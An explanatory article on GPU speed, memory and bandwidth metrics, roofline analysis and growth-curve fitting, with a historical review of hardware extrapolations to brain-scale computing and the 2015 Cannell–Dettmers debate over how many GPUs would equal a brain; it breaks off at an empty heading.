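# Extrapolating GPU computing power, memory and bandwidth, and what the curves implied for AI

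## What the hardware figures measure and how a growth curve is fitted

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many small calculations at the same time. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images in video games, and the chips later became the standard hardware for training neural networks. In the mid-2010s, researchers and forecasters extrapolated from published figures for GPU speed, memory and bandwidth to argue about when computers could support artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary, but the term usually means a system that matches people across most intellectual work.

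An argument from hardware growth to AI combines a forecast about hardware with a claim that a certain amount of hardware is enough for a certain level of ability. Anyone can now check the forecast against the chips that manufacturers later sold, but the claim about ability is much harder to check. Both depend on units that are easy to confuse and on a curve-fitting method in which small choices have large effects.

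### What a GPU does with a neural network

A neural network is a stack of layers. Most of the work in a layer is multiplying its input by a table of learned numbers, called weights or parameters. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 4.2 million weights. To get one output, the chip multiplies each of the 1,024 inputs by its own weight and adds up the products. No output depends on any other, so a chip with enough arithmetic units can compute all 4,096 at once. If the layer receives 512 sets of inputs together (a "batch"), the chip multiplies one matrix by another, which involves about two million independent sums.

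GPUs suit this because they consist mostly of parallel arithmetic units. The A100, which the dominant GPU maker Nvidia released in 2020, has 108 processing blocks, according to Nvidia's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*. Since 2017, Nvidia's datacenter GPUs have also had tensor cores, which are circuits that do only matrix multiplication. The first version multiplied two 4×4 matrices and added a third in one clock cycle, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026).

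Matrix multiplication also does a lot of arithmetic for each number fetched from memory. Doubling the side length of two square matrices multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the data by only four, so large multiplications keep the arithmetic units busy more easily than small ones. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* that Google DeepMind engineers wrote in 2025, gives this as a large part of the reason people build networks around matrix multiplication.

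Running a finished network takes only this forward pass through the layers. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how a small change in each weight would change the network's error. Each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two in the backward pass. One calculates how the layer's weights affect the error, and the other calculates how the layer's input affects it, which is used in the calculation for the preceding layer. As a rule of thumb, a language model therefore takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) to run, and about 6 to train. This leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another, which in a large model outnumber the rest only for texts of about 64,000 tokens or more.

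### The units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Computing 1.5 × 2.25 + 0.5 takes two. The layer above needs 2 × 1,024 × 4,096 FLOP, or about 8.4 million, for a single input.

FLOP/s is the number of floating-point operations performed per second. A chip's peak rate can be calculated from its design. At 16-bit precision, each of the A100's 108 blocks can do 1,024 multiply-adds per clock cycle. Each multiply-add counts as two operations, and the clock runs at 1.41 billion cycles per second, so the peak rate is 312 trillion FLOP/s. Older texts write the rate as FLOPS, and many authors write FLOPs for the total number of operations, so the two are easy to confuse.

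Precision is the number of bits that store each number. FP32 takes 32 bits (four bytes) and FP16 takes 16. Fewer bits mean coarser values: FP16 cannot tell 1.0001 from 1, while FP32 can. They also mean faster arithmetic. For the H100, Nvidia's 2022 datacenter GPU, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) lists about 990 trillion FLOP/s on tensor cores at 16 bits and twice as many operations per second on 8-bit integers. (Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on AI and its hardware.)

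Memory capacity is the number of bytes a GPU's attached memory can hold. At two bytes per parameter, a 16-billion-parameter model takes 32 gigabytes (GB) and fits on an H100 with 80 GB. A 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 GB and needs at least two such chips. Training needs far more memory, because the backward pass reuses intermediate results from the forward pass. How To Scale Your Model calculates that keeping every intermediate result for a 64-layer model with four million tokens per batch would take 84,000 GB. Engineers therefore discard many of those results and recompute them later.

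Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that move between a GPU's memory and its processor. The H100 moves about 3,350 GB per second, so reading all 80 GB of its memory once takes about 24 milliseconds. Nvidia's top datacenter GPUs have used high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor, since 2016.

Interconnect bandwidth is the same measure for traffic between GPUs. Nvidia's links carry 900 GB per second in and out of an H100, seven times as much as the standard PCIe connection. At that rate, the 32 GB model above would take at least 36 milliseconds to leave the chip.

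Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists a peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, with an asterisk because the chip can reach that speed only on "sparse" data, in which at least two of every four consecutive numbers are zero. The peak for ordinary data is half that, and an H100 can usually reach only 80–85% of this lower peak, according to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*.

### The roofline rule

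Whether a program gets anywhere near the peak depends on how much arithmetic it does for each byte it fetches. That ratio is its arithmetic intensity, in FLOP per byte. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, put the limit in one line:

attainable FLOP/s = the lesser of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph with logarithmic scales the limit rises along a slope and then runs flat, like a roof. The corner lies where arithmetic intensity equals peak speed divided by bandwidth, a ratio that training slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026) call "machine balance". Programs to the left of the corner are short of bandwidth, and programs to the right are short of arithmetic. (Williams and his co-authors wrote "operational intensity", to make clear that they counted only traffic to main memory. The Argonne slides count the same traffic under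 the older name.)

Nvidia's V100 of 2017 has a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s and a bandwidth of about 900 GB per second, so its corner is at 139 FLOP per byte. With a batch of 512, the example layer does 315 FLOP per byte, so arithmetic limits its speed. With a batch of one, the chip must still fetch all 4.2 million weights but uses each only once, which comes to 1 FLOP per byte. Fetching the weights takes about 9 microseconds and the arithmetic takes less than 0.1 microseconds, so the attainable speed is 0.9 trillion FLOP/s, under 1% of the peak.

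The number of FLOP per byte in a matrix multiplication depends on the shape of the matrices as well as their size. In Nvidia's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*, multiplying an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix by an 8,192 × 128 matrix gives 124 FLOP per byte, just below the point where the V100's limit changes from memory bandwidth to computing speed. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices gives 2,730.

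Extrapolation is harder because a chip with a higher peak speed may not run a given program faster. Williams and his co-authors compared two AMD processors, the Opteron X2 and its successor, the X4. The X4 had slightly more than four times the peak speed but the same memory bandwidth, which moved the corner from 1.0 to 4.4 FLOP per byte. A program at or below 1 FLOP per byte could therefore expect no gain from the extra arithmetic speed.

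The same rule applies to clusters, with interconnect bandwidth in place of memory bandwidth, but the chips must then do much more computation per byte. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of a multiplication split between two of Google's AI chips (TPUs), connected by a link of 45 GB per second. To stay busy, the chips need about 240 FLOP for each byte from their own memory, but nearly 4,400 FLOP for each byte they exchange.

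All of this gives an upper bound, because it assumes that each number moves once and that there is enough parallel work to fill the chip. Nvidia gives the example of a single thread that performs 16,000 operations on 16 bytes. Its intensity is 1,000 FLOP per byte, but it leaves nearly all of the GPU idle.

### Four quantities under one name

"Compute growth" can refer to any of four things.

| Quantity | Unit | Illustration | What raises it |
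|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of one chip | FLOP/s | 990 trillion (H100, 16-bit) | Better or larger chips, lower precision |
| Price-performance | FLOP/s per dollar | 33 billion, at an assumed $30,000 per chip | Faster chips, lower prices |
| Total speed of a cluster | FLOP/s | 9.9 × 10¹⁷ for 1,000 such chips | All of the above, and more spending |
| Training compute | FLOP | About 10²⁴ for a month on that cluster | All of the above, longer runs, better utilisation |

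If a company buys ten times as many of the same chip, its cluster is ten times as fast, but the chip's speed and price-performance stay the same. If it also trains for three times as long, training compute rises thirtyfold. A new chip with twice the speed at twice the price has the same price-performance as the old one. Price-performance is also reported in different units. Epoch AI's 2023 report spreads the price of a chip over two years of operation and so uses FLOP per dollar, which gives a number tens of millions of times larger than FLOP/s per dollar.

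The quantities connect through a product:

number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds = training compute

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a run achieves. Memory bottlenecks and network delays reduce it, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large distributed runs. A run on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation for 30 days (2.6 million seconds) performs 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

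Sevilla, Heim and colleagues also describe a second method, which counts the operations in the model itself. For a language model this is the 6 FLOP per parameter per token given above, so a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2.4 trillion tokens would also need 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. When a developer publishes enough detail for both methods, each can be used to check the other. Otherwise, the utilisation is often a guess, and raising it from 30% to 50% raises the estimate by two thirds. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts only the operations that train the final version of a system, so the total excludes the laboratory's other computing.

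### Fitting the curve

Forecasters usually assume that a quantity grows by a constant percentage each year:

Y = a·e^(bt)

Here t is time in years, a is the value at the start and b determines how fast Y grows. Taking logarithms gives ln Y = ln a + bt, which is a straight line with slope b. This is why hardware charts have logarithmic vertical axes, and why fitting the curve means finding the best straight line through the logarithms of the data. In one year Y grows by a factor of e^b, so the annual growth rate is e^b − 1. The doubling time T satisfies e^(bT) = 2, so T = ln 2 / b.

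Del Sozzo and colleagues, for example, find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's fastest datacenter GPUs grew 68.7% a year. Then b is ln 1.687, or about 0.523, and the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.523, or about 1.3 years.

When quantities are multiplied, as in the formula for training compute, their values of b add. If the number of chips in a run doubles every year and the speed of a chip doubles every two years, their product doubles every eight months. Training compute can therefore grow steeply even when chip speed grows at a fairly ordinary rate.

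Small differences in b barely affect projections near the data but have a large effect further out. Doubling times of 1.5 and 2.5 years correspond to growth of 59% and 32% a year. After three years the projected increases are 4-fold and 2.3-fold, a gap that the scatter between individual chips could hide. After ten years they are about 100-fold and 16-fold, and after twenty they differ by a factor of 40. Published fits often come with a confidence interval, but it describes the scatter of past chips around a line of constant slope and doesn't account for the slope changing.

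### Choices that move the slope

The result depends on which chips the analyst includes, which precision counts, and which years the data cover.

Del Sozzo and colleagues' 68.7% annual growth rate comes from the fastest Nvidia datacenter GPU of each year. Across all the Nvidia datacenter GPUs in their data, the rate is 62.3%. Over ten years, the first rate gives a 187-fold rise and the second a 127-fold rise. Growth estimates for AI training compute also depend on which models are sampled. OpenAI had found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months, but Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, with roughly ten times as much data, put the doubling time closer to six months.

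Comparing figures at different numerical precisions can distort the growth rate more. In one version of "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, speed rose a thousandfold in eight years, from 19 trillion FLOP/s in 2016 to 20,000 trillion in 2024. The earlier figure is for 16-bit arithmetic and the later one for 4-bit arithmetic on sparse data. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed, so going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of about four, and sparsity doubles that to eight. Without these changes, the gain is roughly 130-fold and the doubling time is about 1.1 years instead of 0.8.

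The choice of years sometimes matters little. Epoch AI moved the starting point of one analysis of training compute between 2017 and 2019 and got much the same results. But the choice matters a great deal when the window contains a one-off jump, such as a switch to a faster number format. In Epoch AI's 2023 report, FP32 speed doubles every 2.3 years, and tensor cores at 16 bits run about eight times as fast, on average, as FP32 on the same chip. If a series follows the 2.3-year trend and switches once from FP32 to 16-bit tensor cores, its doubling time, measured from end to end, is 1.7 years over a twenty-year window that includes the switch and 1.4 years over a ten-year one. Extending the ten-year rate for another decade implicitly assumes a second eightfold jump.

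## The growth curves available by 2016

Forecasters in 2015 had no long record of GPU prices to extrapolate. Nvidia released CUDA, the software that let its GPUs run general-purpose programs, in 2007. The earliest GPU-only estimate of price-performance in Epoch AI's list of prior work dates from 2018. Forecasters therefore used older studies of computers of every kind, and work by supercomputer engineers, who measured processors and memory separately.

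### Moravec and Kurzweil

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, drew one of the best-known older curves in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). The curve shows how much computing speed $1,000 bought in machines from 1900 to 1997, in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). He estimated the brain's speed at 100 million MIPS by scaling up from the retina, and predicted that cheap machines would reach it in the 2020s.

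Moravec's date depended on the price of computing. He thought the largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's computing power, and that their successors would pass it within about ten years. But he doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when physicists needed it, so he based his date on when the price would fall to about $1,000. In his 1998 book chapter *Power and Presence*, he argued that shrinking budgets had already held AI back. AI researchers had $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, but by the 1990s they often worked on personal computers costing a few thousand dollars. Although computation per dollar rose steeply in between, the typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS in 1990, as it had in 1960.

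Moravec's curve also bent upwards. By his reading, the doubling time after the war was two years, but it had fallen to 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. A personal computer of 1997 ran at a little over 100 MIPS, so the brain figure was about a million times higher, or 20 doublings away. When the curve reaches that figure depends on which rate is extended, with 12 months per doubling giving 2017, 18 months giving 2027 and two years giving 2037.

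Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, a project that researches AI forecasting, checked hardware prices against the curve Moravec drew in 1997. Converted into floating-point terms, the curve implied a price of about $1 per billion FLOP/s in 2015, and she found about $3. At one doubling a year, hardware was only about a year and a half behind the curve.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2005) put the brain's computing power higher, at 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023, and one cent to buy it around 2037. The two dates imply a hundred-thousandfold improvement in 14 years, or a doubling every ten months. If one calculation counts as one instruction, his estimate is a hundred times Moravec's, but that is less than seven doublings, and both men's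 forecasts fell in the 2020s.

Kurzweil's better-known date is 2045, when he expects a "singularity" in which machine intelligence transforms human life. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, that date seems to rest largely on a hardware extrapolation and a guess about how much machine computation would cause such a disruption. AI Impacts' reconstruction of his argument begins with $1,000 buying about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. That is only ten times the appendix's figure for 2023, which is hard to reconcile with a doubling every ten months.

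### Price-performance estimates in print

The Yale economist William Nordhaus took the idea for *The Progress of Computing* (2001) from Moravec, but he found some errors and little documentation in Moravec's data, so he went back to original sources. His 2002 revision covers 187 devices and measures computer power in a unit roughly equal to adding twenty nine-digit numbers in a second. He used addition times for the oldest machines and benchmark tests for modern ones. He distrusted MIPS because it counts instructions regardless of how much each one accomplishes, and he compared it to rating an engine by its RPM.

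According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), the 2001 version put growth in computation per dollar at 55% a year since 1940, a doubling time of 1.6 years. The 2002 revision has 49%, or 1.7 years. Growth was far from steady in either version. In the 2001 version, it was below 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s, a doubling time of more than two and a half years, and around 80% a year after 1980, a doubling time of about 14 months.

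In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) wanted to know when someone could afford to simulate a brain in detail. Using John McCallum's list of processor prices, they found that MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years. FLOP/s per dollar, which is more relevant to neural networks, grew more slowly, taking 7.7 years to increase tenfold (confidence interval 6.5 to 9.2).

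In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber then extended a third dataset, by Koh and Magee, to 2014 and concluded that computation per dollar was still growing exponentially, although several other measures were not.

| Estimate | Measure | Time to grow tenfold | Doubling time | Rise if extended for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
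| Nordhaus, 2001 | Standard operations per second per dollar | 5.3 years | 1.6 years | 76-fold |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | MIPS per dollar | 5.6 years | 1.7 years | 59-fold |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | FLOP/s per dollar | 7.7 years | 2.3 years | 20-fold |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber, 2014 | MIPS per dollar | 5.2 years | 1.6 years | 76-fold |

The agreement around 1.6 years is less impressive than it looks, because two of the estimates rely heavily on the same data. AI Impacts pointed out that Koh and Magee took most of their data from Moravec, as Nordhaus had taken much of his. It also noticed that Muehlhauser and Rieber's series seemed to fall sharply in its last few years and appeared to contain only CPUs (the general-purpose processors of ordinary computers).

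A reader of the AI Impacts review could still come away with very different slopes. Over the previous quarter-century, computation per dollar had probably grown tenfold about every four years, which is a doubling time of 1.2 years. For FLOP/s since the 1940s, the review accepted Sandberg and Bostrom's 7.7 years. Extended for a decade, the four-year figure gives a rise of more than 300-fold and the 7.7-year figure about 20-fold. (AI Impacts later added an estimate from prices up to 2017 that was slower than both.)

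Sandberg and Bostrom's projection of when $1 million would buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, their estimate for simulating the brain as a network of spiking neurons, depended heavily on which prices they extrapolated. Commodity computer prices, which improved tenfold every 6.4 years, gave 2042. Supercomputer prices, which improved tenfold every 3.7 years, gave 2019. The different rates of improvement explain only part of this gap, since the two curves were already 15 years apart at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. In a footnote, they mentioned GPUs as a possible shortcut. People were debating whether consumer GPUs already cost only about $0.20 per billion FLOP/s, and if brain simulation could run on such hardware, the gain might be several orders of magnitude.

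### Memory and bandwidth fall behind

Price-performance curves measure arithmetic speed but not memory. Moravec had thought this omission harmless because the ratio of memory to speed had stayed at about one megabyte per MIPS throughout the history of computing. He argued that customers kept the ratio steady by considering whether their next dollar would be more useful spent on speed or on memory.

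That ratio was already falling. Muehlhauser and Rieber quote the computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson on DRAM, the standard main memory in computers. For 20 years, manufacturers quadrupled the capacity of DRAM chips every three years. From 1998 capacity doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once. Computation per dollar grew about tenfold in those same four years, if it kept to its average rate for 2000–2014.

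GPU memory bandwidth grew more slowly than arithmetic speed. Stephen Keckler and colleagues at Nvidia compared the two in 2011, in a chart that *Sorting with GPUs* (Arkhipov, Wu and colleagues, 2017) reproduces. Single-precision (FP32) speed grew about 45% a year, doubling every 1.9 years. Bandwidth had at first nearly doubled every two years, but its growth had slowed in the years just before 2011. Arkhipov and colleagues report that Nvidia expected the gap to keep widening through 2017. They also write that GPU performance was increasing "at a rate of about twice a year", which contradicts the 45% figure and is an example of how loosely people used such rates.

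The fullest set of component rates came from John D. McCalpin of the University of Texas, who created STREAM, a standard test of memory bandwidth. His slides carry no date but include the November 2016 edition of the TOP500 supercomputer ranking. McCalpin, in *Memory Bandwidth and System Balance in HPC Systems*, gives these annual rates (HPC is high-performance computing, and a socket holds one processor):

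| Component | Change per year | Change over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s per socket | Up 50–60% | 58- to 110-fold |
| Memory bandwidth | Up 23% | 7.9-fold |
| Interconnect bandwidth | Up 20% | 6.2-fold |
| Memory latency | Up 4% | 1.5 times as long |

Latency is the delay between a request for data and its arrival, so the 4% increase is a deterioration. A processor can hide the delay by keeping many requests in progress at once. In McCalpin's example, a 2005 chip with a latency of 60 nanoseconds and a bandwidth of 6.4 GB per second needs 384 bytes in transit at all times to use its full bandwidth. GPUs hide the delay by running very large numbers of threads, so the slow growth of bandwidth was the more serious trend for neural networks.

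The projected ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth comes from dividing their growth factors and compounding the result. At the low end, 1.50 / 1.23 is about 1.22, which raised to the tenth power is about 7. At the high end, 1.60 / 1.23 is about 1.30, which compounds to about 14. The corner of the roofline therefore moves to an arithmetic intensity 7 to 14 times higher, while an unchanged program limited by bandwidth speeds up only 7.9-fold (1.23 to the tenth power).

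The trend line in McCalpin's own chart of the measured ratio rises more slowly, by 14.2% a year, or 3.8-fold in ten years. The chart goes back to about 1990 and covers servers rather than GPUs, but the headline rate for arithmetic may also have been too high for ordinary processors. His slides break down the peak speed of two Intel server chips. The 2012 chip had 8 cores (independent processing units), each doing 8 operations per cycle at 3.0 billion cycles per second, for a total of 192 billion FLOP/s. The 2016 chip had 14 cores, each doing 16 operations per cycle at 2.1 billion cycles per second, for a total of 470 billion FLOP/s, so peak speed grew about 25% a year. Two chips are too few to establish a trend, but a forecaster who wanted the ratio would have done better to extend the 14.2% line than to compound the separate rates.

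Even with the gentler slope, the share of running time that a widely used weather model spent on memory access rose from 32% on a system from late 2006 to 70% on a later-generation 12-core Intel chip. McCalpin blamed the slow growth of bandwidth on the connections between chips, which are expensive to add and slow to improve, and on memory cells, whose cycle time had hardly changed in 20 years.

### Nvidia's roadmap for Pascal

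Manufacturers' roadmaps were another, more optimistic source of curves. At its developer conference in March 2015, Nvidia said that Pascal, its GPU generation due in 2016, would be ten times as fast at deep learning as Maxwell, the then-current generation.

That multiple combined several improvements. Pascal would do 16-bit arithmetic at twice the rate of 32-bit arithmetic. Stacked memory would give it three times Maxwell's bandwidth and up to 32 GB of capacity, 2.7 times the 12 GB on Nvidia's new flagship card, the Titan X. Nvidia put the gain from these features at up to fivefold. The rest came from NVLink, a faster connection between GPUs that would let more of them work together on one neural network.

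The tenfold figure was an estimate for a group of connected chips on a favourable task, with half as many bits per number. Mistaking it for one year's growth in the speed of a single chip would give a doubling time of under four months. At McCalpin's 23% a year, bandwidth takes a little over five years to triple, and Nvidia was promising to triple it in one generation by changing the type of memory. That was good news for anyone training neural networks in 2016, but it was no reason to expect the next generation to triple bandwidth again.

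### Doubts at the time

For about three decades, chip designers relied on a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out in 1974. If a transistor's voltage falls along with its dimensions, its power use falls in proportion to its area. Twice as many transistors then fit in the same space without producing more heat, and each can switch faster. Clock speeds rose from 5 million cycles per second in the IBM PC of 1981 to about 2 billion in 2000.

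The rule failed because very small transistors leak current even when they are off, which produces heat that Dennard's calculation left out. Clock speeds levelled off in the early 2000s. Muehlhauser and Rieber date the break to 2004 and note that Kurzweil's 2005 book used an industry roadmap to extend the clock-speed trend to 2016. Actual speeds fell well short of that projection.

Designers began putting more cores on each chip, so computation per dollar kept rising. This suited GPUs, which already got their speed from parallel arithmetic. But more cores produce more heat. McCalpin reports that one Intel server chip could run dense matrix multiplication on only half its cores before it reached its power limit and had to slow down. Engineers call the general problem "dark silicon", meaning that a chip has more transistors than it can switch on at once within its power limit. Muehlhauser and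 Rieber thought it might slow the growth of computation per dollar, the only trend in their survey that still looked strong.

Transistors were also shrinking more slowly. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, had observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip doubled every year, and in 1975 he revised the interval to two years. In July 2015 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said the interval was now closer to two and a half years.

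Moravec had already answered an earlier round of such warnings. Engineers had predicted the end of miniaturisation in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres across, but progress then sped up. He expected the worries of 1996 to prove wrong too, and thought that devices based on quantum interference, or switches made of single molecules, could replace ordinary transistors if necessary. His point about the pessimists' record is fair, but they were right about clock speed. Computation per dollar kept growing anyway because designers found another way to increase it, and the curve could not show whether they would find one again.

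Energy efficiency gave perhaps the clearest sign of a slowdown. In 2010, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey found that computations per joule had doubled every 1.57 years since the 1940s, a trend that became known as Koomey's law. In November 2016, he and Samuel Naffziger, an engineer at the chip maker AMD, reported that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000. At the new rate, efficiency grows about 14-fold in ten years, compared with 83-fold at the old rate.

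Electricity was not yet a large expense. McCalpin put a year's power for a server processor at 5–7% of its purchase price, so a buyer concerned only with cost could have ignored the slowdown. Heat was harder to avoid, because a chip can shed only so many watts, and its efficiency determines how fast it can compute within that limit. Koomey and Naffziger's figures describe computers at peak output. Most computers are idle much of the time, but a cluster training a neural network can run near full load for weeks, so the slowdown fully applies to it.

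## The 2015 debate over how many GPUs would equal a brain

In mid-2015, two people who followed GPU hardware closely estimated when computers would match the human brain. Jacob Cannell (2015) argued in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an article on the rationality forum LessWrong, that a large organisation might soon have enough computing power. Tim Dettmers (2015) thought that supercomputers would probably not match the brain before 2080, as he wrote in *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, a post on his deep learning blog.

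Both men expected AGI to come from something like deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Both also knew that memory and network connections limit GPUs. They disagreed mainly about how much computation a machine needs to match a brain, and their figures differ by a factor of about a million.

### Cannell's universal learner

Cannell drew on neuroscience to argue that enough hardware could produce intelligence, and he contrasted two views of the brain. On the "evolved modularity" view, evolution built specialised programs for tasks such as recognising faces and choosing mates. On the "universal learning" view, which he favoured, the genome supplies a learning mechanism, a reward system, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and experience supplies nearly everything else. If that is right, engineers can build one large learning system and give it suitable data instead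 of designing a separate program for each mental ability.

Cannell's best evidence was an experiment published in *Nature* in 2000, in which researchers rerouted nerves from the eyes of ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That tissue developed the features of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, although less well than normal. He also pointed to blind people who navigate by echoes and process them largely in "visual" cortex, and to deep learning, where simple training methods on fast GPUs had taken the lead in vision and speech tests.

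One commenter objected that specialised regions sit in similar places in everyone's brain, and that damage to one can remove a single ability, such as recognising faces. Cannell replied that this is expected under both views, because damaging hardware also damages whatever software it has learned. The commenter's point about data matters more for a hardware forecast. A network needed about a million pairs of sentences to translate at below human level, while people learn from much less. A network as large as the brain could therefore fit on the available GPUs and still take far too long to train. The ferret experiments show that brain tissue is flexible, but they didn't measure how much computation its learning takes.

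Cannell expected AGI around when researchers could train networks with about as many neurons and synapses (the connections between neurons) as the brain. He put a single GPU's capacity at around 10 million neurons and 10 billion synapses, with many of the synapses sharing a stored weight. His figures for the brain were 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, so matching it on either count would take about 10,000 GPUs.

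### 1,000 GPUs or 15,000

In the comments, a reader who put the brain at 150 trillion synapses calculated that matching it would take 15,000 GPUs, and asked why Cannell had earlier suggested 1,000. Cannell answered that an artificial network need not reproduce the brain's circuits. Neurons are slow, so the brain needs wide circuits with few steps in sequence, while a chip can run a smaller circuit through many more steps in the same time. He added that biological synapses are noisy and redundant. He equated 1,000 GPUs with 10¹⁵ operations per second, and guessed that very efficient future technology could match a brain with 10¹³ or less, the equivalent of at most ten GPUs.

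The reader then calculated that a company like Google could easily spend $100 million on 100,000 GPUs. At 1,000 GPUs per brain, its first AGI would run at 100 times human speed. Cannell thought this sounded about right, but he also admitted that his count of synapses per GPU was a gross oversimplification, and offered a formula instead:

B × FLOP/s = M × F × N

M is the number of copies of a network running together, F is how many times per second each copy updates, and N is the number of synapses in each copy. The right-hand side is therefore the number of synapse updates per second. B is the number of updates the software gets from each operation. In 2015, Cannell put B at about 1 and thought it was doubling roughly every year. Updating a synapse takes at least one operation, so B can rise much above 1 only if the software skips or combines updates.

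In his example, a GPU performing 10¹² FLOP/s runs 100 copies of a billion-synapse network at 10 updates per second (10 Hz). That is 100 × 10 × 10⁹ = 10¹² synapse updates per second, so B is 1. A single copy on the same GPU runs at only about 50 Hz, or 5 × 10¹⁰ synapse updates per second, so B falls to 0.05 and 95% of the GPU's arithmetic capacity goes unused.

Memory bandwidth explains the loss, because a single copy is a batch of one. A billion weights at four bytes each take up 4 GB, so running at 50 Hz means reading 200 GB per second. The arithmetic units could run the network at 1,000 Hz, but the memory would then have to deliver 4,000 GB per second, more than even the H100 of 2022 can. When 100 copies run together, each weight is read once for all of them, so running at 10 Hz takes only 40 GB per second for the weights. Each copy runs at a fifth of the speed, but the chip does 20 times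 as much work.

This means "1,000 GPUs per brain" is an average over 100 copies. Cannell thought that a trillion synapses at 10 Hz was borderline plausible for a brain-like system and that 10 trillion at 100 Hz was more realistic. By the formula, 100 copies of the larger system need 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 100,000 GPUs. With B at 0.05, a single copy on 1,000 GPUs would run at 5 Hz instead of 100. At four bytes per weight, it wouldn't even fit, because 10 trillion weights take 40,000 GB and 1,000 of Nvidia's 12 GB flagship cards hold 12,000 GB.

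The reader's hundredfold speed is also an average. A single copy spread over all 100,000 GPUs would run at about 500 Hz, five times the target speed, even if communication between GPUs took no time. $100 million would buy something closer to 100 minds at human speed. Cannell thought this nearly as useful as one very fast mind, because the copies would share their weights and each would learn from all the others' experience. But he doubted that 100,000 GPUs could work together in 2015, when no supercomputer had that many. He expected hardware and software would first have to pass some minimum level, after which progress could be sudden.

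He also thought the research would cost far more than $100 million. He estimated that modern image-recognition networks had taken 40,000 attempts to develop, assuming about 100 researchers had each tested ten designs a year for 40 years. He multiplied that by roughly 20 to get a million full tests of an AGI design. If each test lasted ten simulated years and each simulated year took ten GPU-years, the total would be 100 million GPU-years, or $100 billion at $1,000 per GPU-year. That is about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, spread over a million tests.

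This estimate assumes that ten GPUs equal one brain. If it took 1,000, the same research programme would cost $10 trillion, so Cannell's forecast that AGI was near depended on the ten-GPU figure, which was his most optimistic.

### Dettmers's neuron as a network

Dettmers thought that Kurzweil and others underestimated the brain's computing power because their neuroscience was out of date. The usual method multiplied the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron and by a firing rate, which he gave as about 200 times a second. This method treats a neuron as a simple adding device. But experiments published in 2013 had shown that dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its signals, produce their own electrical spikes, which matter for information processing. A neuron therefore does some of its computing before any signal reaches its main body.

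Dettmers modelled each neuron as a small convolutional network, which slides a small table of weights, called a filter, across its inputs and multiplies and adds at every position. His filters had one dimension for the branches of a dendrite, one for the dendrites and one for time. He chose five time steps because people need roughly 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object reliably, which is 2.4 to 6 frames of ordinary video.

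Most of the detail went into the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that contains about three quarters of its neurons:

| Cell type in the cerebellum | Number of cells | Input synapses per cell | Filter size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granule cells | 50 billion | About 15 | 3 × 4 × 5 |
| Purkinje cells | 100 million | About 100,000 | 10 × 1,000 × 5 |

From these numbers he calculated that the brain performs 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. He called this a lower bound, because he had left out learning, the regulation of genes inside neurons, and the many brain cells that are not neurons.

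"Lower bound" is the wrong term, though, because the amount of computation one demanding method needs can't be a minimum for every method. Dettmers himself noted that brain simulations use Euler's method for solving differential equations, which needs much less computation and reproduces the activity of real neurons well enough. He reasonably preferred convolution because programmers know how to train it, so that a network can form something like memories.

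His figure also depends almost entirely on the Purkinje cells. Modelling one as a filter of 50,000 weights applied to 500,000 inputs (100,000 synapses at five time steps) takes up to 25 billion multiplications, compared with 4,500 for a granule cell. By this estimate, all the Purkinje cells together do about 10,000 times as much computing as all the granule cells, although they make up only about 0.1% of the brain's neurons. If the estimate for a Purkinje cell were wrong by some factor, the total would be wrong by nearly the same factor.

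### Peak speed and practical speed

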